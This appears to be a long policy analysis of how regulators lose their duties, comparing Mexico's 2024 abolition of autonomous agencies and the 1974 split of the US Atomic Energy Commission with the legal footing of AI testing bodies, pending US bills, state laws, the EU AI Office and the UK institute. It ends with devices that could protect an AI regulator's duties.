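Mexico's constitution gave several regulators autonomy from the government, including three whose work governments often find inconvenient. INAI protected personal data and could order public bodies to release information, Cofece enforced competition law, and the IFT regulated telecommunications and broadcasting.

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed abolishing several of Mexico's autonomous agencies in February 2024, when his party, Morena, and its allies lacked the two-thirds majorities they needed to amend the constitution. In the June election they won two-thirds of the lower house and came close in the Senate. Claudia Sheinbaum, who became president in October, took up the proposal.

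Mexico's lower house approved the proposal on 20 November by 347 to 128, 13 votes more than necessary, according to Mexico News Daily. Bloomberg's *Mexico Congress Takes First Step to Scrap Some Regulatory Bodies* (2024) reported that the coalition was then still one vote short in the Senate. The Senate passed the proposal a week later by 86 to 42. According to Mexico News Daily's *Goodbye INAI*, this was exactly the required two-thirds, so the proposal would have failed if one senator had changed sides.

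The amendment also needed approval from a majority of the 32 state legislatures, most of which Morena controlled. Congress confirmed on 10 December that enough states had agreed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Decree Proposing the Amendment of Various Articles of the Political Constitution* records, and the government published the amendment ten days later. An amendment passed in October had already barred courts from reviewing constitutional changes, so the regulators' supporters had little chance of stopping this one in court.

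Mexico's government said it wanted to simplify the bureaucracy and reduce costs and corruption, according to International IDEA's *Transparency watchdog and other autonomous bodies are abolished* (2024). Opposition parties, businesses and civil society groups objected that the change would concentrate power and weaken competition and access to information (LatinNews' *Mexico bids farewell to autonomous agencies* (2024)). Newsday reported that foreign investors also feared favouritism.

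Congress set the details in ordinary laws during 2025. INAI closed in March, and Cofece and the IFT continued until October. The table shows who took over their main duties.

| Duty | Old holder | New holder | Independence of the new holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing refusals to release federal government information | INAI | Transparencia para el Pueblo, a unit of the anti-corruption ministry | Low: it belongs to the same executive whose refusals it reviews |
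| Protecting personal data held by companies | INAI | The anti-corruption ministry | Low: a minister directs the work |
| Enforcing competition law | Cofece, and the IFT for telecommunications and broadcasting | National Antimonopoly Commission, attached to the economy ministry | Moderate: the law promises technical independence, and the Senate confirms the President's five nominees |
| Regulating telecommunications | IFT | Telecommunications Regulatory Commission, inside the government's digital agency | Limited: the law promises technical independence, but the government's agency sets policy and houses the regulator |

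Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada has rules on competition authorities and telecommunications regulators. This probably helps explain why Mexico kept separate commissions for those two fields but moved INAI's work into a ministry.

The reform also abolished the regulators for energy and for oil and gas, and two bodies that evaluated education and social policy. According to Mondaq's *Constitutional Reform on Organizational Simplification*, the evaluation of social policy went to the national statistics institute, which the constitution also makes autonomous. That transfer did little obvious harm to independence. The loss is clearer in education, where the ministry now evaluates the system it runs.

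A person seeking a document that a ministry wants to hide has lost more than the transfer of "functions" suggests. They can still appeal, but the appeal now goes to another part of the President's administration. INAI's mistakes and the accusations of waste against it were reasons to reform it, but not reasons to have the government review its own refusals.

### The Atomic Energy Commission, a useful reassignment

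From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged companies to build nuclear power stations and decided whether the stations were safe. It also produced nuclear weapons. By the early 1970s critics argued that its interest in promoting nuclear power had made its safety rules too weak. At public hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor after an accident, researchers from the AEC's own laboratories questioned whether its rules were adequate.

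Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave licensing and safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research, development and weapons production to another new agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy. The Act needed only ordinary majorities and the President's signature. The House approved the final text almost unanimously, President Ford signed it in October, and the new bodies began work in January 1975.

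People backed the split for different reasons. Safety critics wanted a regulator with no stake in the industry's growth. After the 1973 oil embargo, the Nixon and Ford administrations wanted a single agency to lead energy research. Many supporters of nuclear power also accepted the split because a separate regulator might be more credible with the public.

A rule forbidding Congress to reassign the AEC's core duties would have blocked this reform. Licensing reactors was central to the AEC's work, and the 1974 law took it away completely. If the Constitution had named the AEC and a court had applied Minnesota's test, Congress would probably have needed a constitutional amendment. Until one was ratified, safety inspectors would have kept working for an agency that was also trying to get more reactors built.

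Reassigning the AEC's promotional duties removed a conflict of interest from the regulator's legal mandate, but its staff took longer to change their habits. The NRC inherited many of the AEC's regulatory staff and rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

The AEC and INAI both lost their duties to other bodies, but the new holders had opposite incentives. Congress took nuclear safety away from the AEC, which wanted reactors built, while Mexico moved appeals about secret documents from INAI to the government that wanted to keep them secret. It therefore helps to judge a reassignment by whether the new holder has more or less reason than the old one to be lenient. Moving model testing from the imaginary AI Safety Commission to a trade ministry would fail that test and moving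 it the other way would pass, but a clause that banned all transfers would stop both.

### Constitutional and statutory rank compared

Among these cases, only Mexico's regulators clearly had constitutional protection. Hungary's ombudsman was an intermediate case, because the old constitution allowed for the office but did not name it.

| Office | Legal rank | Route | Votes needed | Speed | Outcome |
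|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment | Statutory | Congress ended its funding | Majorities in both houses and the President's signature, on a budget bill | About three months from the first House votes to closure | The statute survives; the GAO does some of the work |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Statutory | The Knesset left the post vacant, then abolished it | None for the vacancy; a majority for abolition | The work stopped when the first term ended | The duties largely disappeared |
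| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Statutory, under a general clause of the old constitution | A new constitution and a new law on ombudsmen | Two-thirds of parliament for the constitution | About eight months from adoption to taking effect | A deputy has the task but cannot investigate alone |
| Mexico's INAI, Cofece and IFT | Constitutional | Constitutional amendment, then ordinary laws | Two-thirds in both chambers and a majority of state legislatures | One month from the lower house vote to publication; up to ten more for successors to take over | Less independent bodies hold the duties |
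| US Atomic Energy Commission | Statutory | An ordinary law divided it | Majorities in both houses and the President's signature | About a year from the first House vote to the new bodies' opening | A separate regulator took over safety |

These five cases were chosen because an office lost its duties, so they cannot show how often this happens. They leave out offices whose opponents tried and failed, and offices that nobody attacked because their legal protection looked too strong. They also cannot isolate the effect of constitutional status, because Mexico's regulators differed from OTA in their powers, their enemies and the strength of the governing coalition, and any of these could explain the different outcomes. The cases can show that a particular way of removing an office's duties works, and a single beneficial reassignment is enough to disprove the claim that all reassignments are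 harmful.

With that caution, the table offers little evidence that constitutional status slows a determined government. Mexico's amendment faced the highest voting requirements of the five cases but passed its formal stages in a month, while splitting the AEC needed only ordinary majorities and took about a year. Speed seems to have depended more on whether one coalition controlled every body that had to agree.

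Constitutional rank protected Mexico's regulators while López Obrador's coalition lacked the votes to amend the constitution. He could not abolish them by amendment before the 2024 election, and even afterwards the result depended on one Senate vote. An ordinary statute would have protected them much less, since his coalition already had a simple majority in both chambers. Once the coalition had enough votes, it could remove the regulators and the clauses protecting them in a single amendment. Hungary's governing parties had gone further in 2011 and replaced the whole constitution.

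The protection is stronger if someone outside the governing coalition must also agree to a change. Minnesota's legislature could not abolish the state treasurer's office without the voters' approval. Mexico's constitution required the consent of the state legislatures, but this was a weaker check because the party that controlled Congress also controlled most of them.

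## AI regulators and institutes as the law stands in December 2026

Unlike Mexico's regulators, which had a place in the constitution, the American and British institutes that test AI models don't have even a founding statute. Several bills in Congress would give the American institute one or create a stronger body beside it, but most would put the new regulator under a member of the President's Cabinet.

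### The US testing centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has still not formally authorised CAISI.

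Lutnick renamed the institute without a vote in Congress, and a later secretary could close it or change its work the same way. Congress's main influence is through the budget. The renamed centre cannot make a developer submit a model. It works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by agreement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

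The federal government's newer arrangement for seeing models before release also has no basis in statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give agencies access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before a wider release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits. Trump or the next President can revoke the order by issuing another.

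### What the June draft would change

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require the Commerce Secretary to establish CAISI within 60 days of enactment and would list the centre's duties in law. The Secretary would then need an act of Congress to abolish the centre or drop one of those duties.

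The draft would do much less about who controls the centre. The Secretary would appoint its Director and other staff. The Director would have no fixed term or for-cause protection, so the ruling in *Slaughter* would make little difference.

The centre would also hold only parts of the four duties of the imaginary AI Safety Commission:

- **Testing.** The centre could evaluate models using public information or whatever developers chose to share. Compulsory checks would fall to independent verification organizations, which are private auditors that the centre licenses.
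- **Incidents.** Developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the centre within 15 days of discovering them.
- **Standards.** The centre would write voluntary standards. The power to make binding rules on developers' safety plans would belong to the Secretary.
- **Halting a model.** The centre would have no such power. It could refer a developer to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

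The centre's strongest power would therefore be to license auditors. Every developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year would have to hire a licensed auditor and be audited at least every six months. The auditor would check whether the developer was following its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough.

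Much of the licensing section is mandatory. Before granting a licence, the Director must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The Director must also revoke the licence if the auditor loses that independence or its methods become obsolete.

But the draft defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A Director who expects enormous benefits from AI could therefore approve almost any safety plan.

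#### Money and the three-year limit

The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre in the financial years 2027 to 2029. That is nearly seven times its current appropriation, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts at $15 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money before the centre could receive it.

A second source of income would give the centre more protection. The Director could charge auditors and large developers fees up to the cost of the work, and the money would go into a separate Treasury account. The Director could spend it without waiting for Congress to appropriate it, so a vote to cut the centre's budget would not stop all of its work. Congress could still cut the fees by changing the law, as it cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding in 2025.

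The larger weakness is that the centre's founding section would expire three years after enactment. The developers' reporting duties, the audits and the limits on state law would expire at the same time. Developers would not have to hire an auditor until a year after enactment, so auditing would be compulsory for about two years.

With an expiry date, the centre's opponents would only have to block renewal in one house, an advantage that yearly funding also gave opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment. The Secretary could keep the centre open after the expiry date, but on the same informal basis as today.

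Trahan's office defends the time limit on preemption as a way to keep Congress engaged while technology and case law change. Having the centre expire at the same time as preemption could also give the centre's supporters leverage. If developers asked Congress to renew the limits on state law, supporters could insist on renewing the centre too. This would work only if developers value preemption more than they dislike the audits.

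### How the plan became two offices

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the full draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. The split also divided the duties the draft had given to CAISI.

On 25 June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A substitute text prepared for that committee, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), describes a much weaker body than the June draft. The centre would stay inside NIST but be renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text authorises $20 million a year instead of $100 million and limits the centre to 15 specially paid experts. The centre would last five years, and the text denies its Director "any regulatory, rulemaking,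 or enforcement authority".

The substitute text also lets the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department or make it an agency in its own right. If the Secretary carries out the study, Congress gets a copy within 30 days.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would give the regulatory duties to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would license the auditors, set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and receive incident reports.

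*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary's position rests on a single line in the bill's definitions, which says only that the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. The President appoints the department's other under secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. The post also notes that the bill never mentions CAISI and has no section establishing an office. The bill authorises no funding beyond limited fees and grants no special hiring powers, yet many of the new official's regulations would be due within 180 days.

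The FRONTIER Act would give the power to halt a model to the Commerce Secretary, one level above the Under Secretary. After consulting the Under Secretary, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is the strongest power in either version, but it would belong to a Cabinet member whose department also promotes American business.

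If Congress passed both bills, one office in the Commerce Department would test models by agreement and another would license the private auditors, but neither could order a halt. The duties that the June draft gave to a single centre would have been reassigned before any of them became law.

#### A regulator that can only shrink its own reach

The FRONTIER Act also lets the Under Secretary change which developers it covers, without a vote in Congress. Regulations could raise, but not lower, the computing threshold for a frontier model or the thresholds for a developer's revenue and spending.

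If researchers found a way to train a dangerous model with half the usual computing power, putting it below 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it. The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency when setting thresholds, but such advances are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold.

The bill limits this power by requiring the thresholds to be the ones best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and by requiring the Under Secretary to publish the reasons for each review, at least every two years. But a developer left just above a threshold has an obvious reason to lobby for an increase, and only Congress could lower the threshold.

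The bill already narrows the June draft by having licensed auditors assess only "very large" developers, meaning those that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Smaller developers would need an ordinary outside audit of whether they follow their own plans.

### Proposals for a new agency

Other members of Congress want a regulator outside the Commerce Department. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would ban the release of superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, as Crowell & Moring explain.

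This gives developers an unusual reason to want a regulator, since they could not resume work without one, but they would have less reason to care whether it was effective. A Congress under pressure to end the pause could meet the condition by creating a small agency with few duties, unless the bill specified what the agency had to be able to do.

In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a National AI Charter Authority, modelled on federal licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the proposal as a legislative framework not yet introduced as a bill. Every AI company would need a charter, renewable every ten years. The Authority would grant charters to companies worth less than $1 billion, manage federal testing and oversee compliance. Charter fees would pay for its work.

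Congress would decide on charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. The Authority would never have this power, so no later law could take it away. But an independent regulator is meant to keep decisions about individual companies away from politicians who need campaign money, and this plan would have those politicians decide on the largest companies' charters.

The framework also lets federal safety inspectors trigger an emergency shutdown. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The framework, Lieu's bill and the FRONTIER Act each give much the same duty to a different holder. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, has proposed an independent AI safety agency, but his framework would need a bill to settle how the agency's head could be independent after *Slaughter*.

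### Prospects in the new Congress

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and a member has to reintroduce it.

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the separate bills could be recombined for a floor vote in December. Trahan has since been rewriting the act and may go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their own successors.

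Democrats have enough votes to pass a bill in the House without Republican support. In the Senate, they need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end debate. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry.

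In early December, members had not agreed on what a final bill should include, whether federal rules should displace state ones, or which committees should be in charge. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite.

A modest law looks more likely than an independent agency. Disclosure, incident reporting and outside audits have support in both parties, and draft texts already exist. At the conference Saxena covered in September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits. They may agree partly because those measures don't settle the hardest question, which is who can stop a model.

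A regulator created in 2027 would need votes from both parties, so it would begin with support from both. That is an advantage, because agencies created under one-party control survived poorly after a full change of power in Lewis's data. But the compromise might also leave the regulator with few duties worth protecting.

### State offices and federal preemption

States have moved faster than Congress. New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq.

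California legislators have also proposed giving state offices work similar to CAISI's licensing role. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency.

A state legislature can change any of these duties by an ordinary law. California's attorney general is a constitutional officer, but the core-function rule would probably not protect the duty to enforce a 2025 AI statute, because that duty can hardly be part of what voters understood by "attorney general" when they adopted the constitution.

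Federal preemption could end the same duties without any vote in the state. Under the June draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating how developers build AI models. The words "continue in effect" extend the ban to laws that states have already passed, although Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes it as a ban on new state laws.

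If Congress enacted that text, the office in New York's Department of Financial Services would still exist in state law, with its staff and budget, but it could no longer enforce rules on how developers build models. Even an AI commission named in a state's constitution could lose its work in the same way, because a valid federal law overrides state constitutions as well as state statutes.

Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the New York, California and Illinois laws by making similar requirements national. The states' remaining role would go to their attorneys general, who could request the incident and audit reports that developers and auditors send to CAISI, and could sue developers that broke the rules. Developers would no longer report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's specialist office would have to rely on what the state's attorney general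 chose to share.

In effect, Congress would reassign a state duty from one state office to another. State attorneys general are experienced litigators, and most are elected, which makes some more independent of the governor than an office in a state department. But they do not usually employ people who can judge whether an AI safety plan is technically sound.

Under the draft, states could still regulate AI systems once a developer had released them, and could apply general laws on matters such as civil rights and consumer privacy. A state office might be able to continue testing chatbots already on sale, but it could not test models before release. Developers and states would probably go to court over rules that affected models both before and after release.

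The draft would ban state laws on developing "any" AI model, but its new federal duties apply mainly to companies above the computing and revenue thresholds. State rules for smaller developers would disappear without a federal substitute. For example, California's AB 2013 requires developers of every size to publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office presents overriding that law as a benefit because it would spare start-ups and open-source developers the work.

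Supporters of preemption argue that complying with fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies down without protecting consumers much better. This concern is fair for rules on how developers train a model, because a company cannot easily train a different version for each state. It applies less to accident reporting requirements, which a company can meet by sending the same report to several offices.

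The FRONTIER Act's preemption covers fewer subjects but could still override these laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, reports that the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the Act would displace. The post adds that the July bill dropped the June draft's protections for employees who report wrongdoing. Under Trahan's November outline, by contrast, state laws stricter than the federal one would remain in force.

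Congress has rejected preemption before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed. In December 2025 the administration instead issued an executive order directing the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, that effort had stalled in the courts.

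The executive order left the state laws in force but pressured states to repeal them. A legislature that gave in would have to repeal its own law, and voters could see who was responsible. Federal preemption removes a duty in state law without a vote by the state legislature, so legislators can truthfully tell voters that they did not vote to give it up.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 splits enforcement between national authorities and the European Commission. Article 70 requires each member state to name at least one authority that supervises AI systems on its market and at least one that oversees the bodies that certify them. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and have adequate money, staff and technical resources. Germany's government chose the Bundesnetzagentur for most of this work.

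Article 70 requires a level of independence but lets each state choose its authority. A national parliament can therefore move AI supervision to another body, provided that body is independent and has enough resources. The wording is weaker than the "complete independence" that EU law required of data protection authorities, so a government could argue that it allows some ministerial oversight. The Act is stricter about AI used in policing, border control and the courts, where the authority must be a data protection authority or meet the same conditions as one.

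The independence requirement does not apply to the EU's own AI Office. The Commission set up the Office by its own decision in January 2024, inside its digital policy department. Under the Act, the Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the main chatbots, and entrusts the work to the Office. The legal duty belongs to the Commission, which can reorganise the Office or replace its head without amending the Act.

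The Commission therefore supervises the most powerful models in Europe, though it is a political executive that also wants a successful European AI industry, while an authority overseeing hiring software in a small member state must be independent. The Commission is at least somewhat removed from national governments, which may favour particular companies.

In its proposal for the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, the Commission sought to transfer more supervision from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office would oversee many AI systems whose provider had also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This is practical, since one office could examine a model and the product built on it together. But it would also move those cases from national authorities, which must be independent,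 to the AI Office, which need not be.

Changing the AI Act takes a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states, normally 55 per cent of them representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. These requirements give a national authority little protection when the EU's institutions agree to centralise its work.

### The United Kingdom

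Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Ministers can change its work or close it without asking Parliament, which votes money for the department as a whole.

In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate to make the institute a separate public body, but the institute still has no statute. A private member's bill introduced in March 2025 by Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would have a minister create an AI Authority by regulations to coordinate the existing regulators. A minister could also use regulations to change the Authority's functions or dissolve it without a new act of Parliament, after consulting people of the minister's choice.

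### Who controls each body

The table shows who can change a body's duties separately from who controls its leadership and funding. For American federal bodies, "act of Congress" means majorities in both houses and the President's signature, or two-thirds of both houses if the President vetoes the bill.

| Body | Who can change its duties | Who can dismiss its head | Who controls its money |
|---|---|---|---|
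| CAISI today | The Commerce Secretary, without a vote | The Commerce Secretary | Congress, through appropriations |
| CAISI under the June draft | Congress, by an act; the duties also expire after three years | The Commerce Secretary | Congress, except for fees the Director may collect and spend |
| NIST centre under the AI Security and Innovation Act | Congress, by an act; the duties also expire after five years | The Commerce Secretary | Congress, through appropriations |
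| Under Secretary for AI Security under the FRONTIER Act | Congress, by an act; the Under Secretary can also narrow which developers the law covers | The Commerce Secretary | Congress, through appropriations, with limited fees |
| National AI Charter Authority | Congress, by an act, if it creates the Authority | A bill would have to settle this | Charter fees |
| New York's office under the RAISE Act | The state legislature and governor, by an ordinary law; Congress, by preemption | The state's Department of Financial Services | The state legislature, through the budget |
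| National authorities under the EU AI Act | National parliaments, within the Act's limits; EU institutions, by amending the Act | National law decides | National budgets, which must provide adequate resources |
| EU AI Office | The Commission for its internal work; EU institutions, by amending the Act | The Commission | The Commission, within the EU budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers, without a vote | The department | The department, from money Parliament approves |

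## Devices that could protect an AI regulator's duties

Several legal and organisational devices could make it harder to remove an AI regulator's duties. California already uses some of them for its privacy agency, and recent essays propose others for AI. The constitutional clause, treaty duty and notice rule described below are inferred from the court rulings and case histories, so their effect on an AI regulator is a prediction.

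### A constitutional clause that names duties

A constitution could list an office's duties, so that judges would not have to infer them from its title. An invented first draft might read:

> To protect the public from serious harm, the AI Safety Commission shall test the AI systems most capable of causing such harm and halt any it finds too dangerous.

A court that reasoned as Poland's did about its broadcasting council could rely on the stated purpose. Testing and halting would also become duties prescribed by the constitution, which New Mexico's judges said a legislature could not take away. A law giving testing to the trade ministry would contradict the constitution, and abolishing the Commission would require a constitutional amendment.

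The draft does less against a subtler law. "Shall test" binds the Commission but not developers, so the legislature could make submission voluntary and leave the Commission with a duty to test models that nobody sends. It could also let developers choose a private firm, as Minnesota's counties may, and argue that the Commission still tests whenever it rechecks the firm's work. A second version closes both gaps:

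> To protect the public from serious harm, no developer may use or release an AI system that could be among the most dangerous of its time until the AI Safety Commission has itself tested the system and found the risk acceptable.

But this version drops the halt order, so the Commission might be unable to stop a system that proved dangerous after release. Naming some duties also weakens an office's claim to the others, because opponents could argue, as Minnesota's lawyers did about the treasurer's bond record, that the drafters knew how to protect a duty when they wanted to.

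The clause's weakest phrase is "among the most dangerous of its time". It avoids a computing threshold that would go out of date, but someone has to decide which models it covers. If the legislature defined the phrase to cover only two models, a judge would have to decide whether that defeated the clause's purpose. The clause also does not protect the Commission's budget or leadership. A state constitution could protect the commissioners from dismissal, because *Slaughter* concerns the President's powers and not a governor's, but it could not stop Congress from overriding the whole clause.

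### California's initiative statutes

In some states, voters can pass a law themselves and limit how the legislature may change it. California Globe explains that under California's constitution, legislators need the voters' approval to amend or repeal such a law unless the law itself allows otherwise. Consumer Watchdog's *Amendments to Prop 103* (2026) quotes the state's Supreme Court as calling the voters' power over such amendments "absolute", including the power to attach conditions.

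The quotation comes from the California Supreme Court's *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995). The case concerned an exemption much like one a legislature might give to a class of AI models. Proposition 103, passed in 1988, required insurers to get the Insurance Commissioner's approval before raising rates. The legislature could amend the proposition only by a two-thirds vote and only "to further its purposes". In 1990 legislators exempted surety insurance, which pays out if, for example, a builder fails to finish a job. The court unanimously rejected the exemption, and the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the ruling opened the way for about $100 million in refunds.

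The Commissioner had lost authority over only a small part of the market, so the exemption would almost certainly have passed Minnesota's empty-shell test. The initiative gave stronger protection because judges compared the new law with the voters' stated purpose and did not have to ask how much work the Commissioner had left.

#### Proposition 24

California's privacy agency shows how this protection works for a technology regulator. In 2018, more than 629,000 voters signed petitions for a privacy initiative, and the legislature responded by passing its own privacy law. The next year, legislators considered many amendments to that law, some of which would have significantly weakened it, according to the findings in *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020* (2020). Voters approved this act, known as Proposition 24, in November 2020.

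Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, which can make rules, audit businesses and fine them. Before Proposition 24, the attorney general was the only public enforcer. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, complains in *California Privacy Protection Agency* that this sole enforcement role had been a major part of the deal behind the 2018 law. Voters can evidently use an initiative to move duties as well as to protect them.

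The California Legislature may amend Proposition 24 by a simple majority if the change is consistent with the purposes in the law's third section and furthers them. Micheli's *Vote requirements for the Legislature to amend voter-approved ballot measures* reports that most initiatives that allow amendment require more votes, usually two-thirds. The clause still allows routine changes. In 2024 the Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3286* moved the job of adjusting the law's money thresholds for inflation from the attorney general to the agency. SCOCAblog's *The Blattner doctrine* reports that legislators have used a similar clause to amend California's Political Reform Act more than 200 times.

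Proposition 24's amendment rule may not protect the agency's independence. The proposition's second section calls for "an independent watchdog", but the rule refers only to the third section, which asks for "vigorous administrative and civil enforcement". Legislators could therefore move the agency's work to a department under the governor and argue that the change is allowed because enforcement would remain vigorous. A court might reject that argument, but an AI initiative would be safer if its list of purposes included keeping the tester independent.

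#### Pressure on the agency's AI rules

Proposition 24 required the agency to write rules on automated decision-making, which includes software that helps decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. Business groups and legislators said the draft rules would cost too much and interfere with the legislature's own work on AI. Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24 and sat on the agency's board, warned in April 2025 that the agency would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board that it could do what the initiative required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side*.

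In May the board voted unanimously to narrow the rules. It removed behavioural advertising and the phrase "artificial intelligence" from them, and limited which automated tools they covered. Carrier Management (2025) reports the staff's estimate that first-year costs to business would fall from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90 per cent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The executive director and Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting, had both recently left. The board adopted the rules in July 2025, and they apply from 1 January 2027.

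Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, says that the agency gave in to large companies. Newsom's defenders could answer that the board had gone further than voters asked. Either way, the agency kept its duties to write and enforce the rules, but political pressure changed how it used that power. The governor, the attorney general and legislative leaders choose the five board members and can replace them, so the initiative does little to limit their control over the agency.

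The voters' text set a minimum. The board's chair, Jennifer Urban, said the staff had "really cut to the bone" within what the statute allowed, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT*. If the legislature had written an ordinary law, it could have lowered that minimum too.

An initiative does not protect against federal preemption, and Proposition 24 by its own terms gives way to federal law. In April 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) objected to the SECURE Data Act, a bill in Congress that would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions. The bill would end the agency's enforcement powers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Opposes ‘Weaker’ Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). CalPrivacy's best defence may be the people who use its services. More than 280,000 Californians had already used its new tool to ask data brokers (companies that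 trade in personal information) to delete their records.

### A treaty duty to keep an independent body

A government could promise other countries that it would keep an independent AI regulator with certain powers. The promise would discourage abolishing the regulator or transferring it to a ministry, because other governments could complain or retaliate. This inference rests mainly on Mexico, where a trade agreement probably helped to keep separate competition and telecommunications regulators, and on the South African ruling that relied on anti-corruption treaties. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI already requires oversight bodies that act independently and have adequate powers, but gives each country some freedom in how it deals with private companies.

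A treaty protects a regulator's duties only to the extent that other governments want to enforce it. A government whose companies want easy access to a foreign market may welcome a weaker AI regulator there. American courts also apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty when the two conflict, so in the United States a treaty would make transferring the regulator's duties diplomatically harder but not unlawful.

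### Fees that the regulator can spend

Funding a regulator through fees on developers can protect it from a yearly budget vote like the one that closed the Office of Technology Assessment. The June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* and Representative Jayapal's charter plan both propose such fees. Lewis's estimates for agencies exempt from normal budget review offer some tentative support for the idea that fees would give this protection.

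Fee income protects a regulator much less if the regulator needs permission to spend it. CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025* gives the agency's budget as about $15.8 million from three sources. Proposition 24 provides a standing sum of $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living. Data brokers also pay fees into a separate fund, but the agency has to ask for authority to spend the money. It requested another $2.477 million from that fund for 2025–26 in its *Data Broker Deletion Request Opt-Out Platform*. A legislature that wanted to stop the work could refuse such a request and let the money accumulate.

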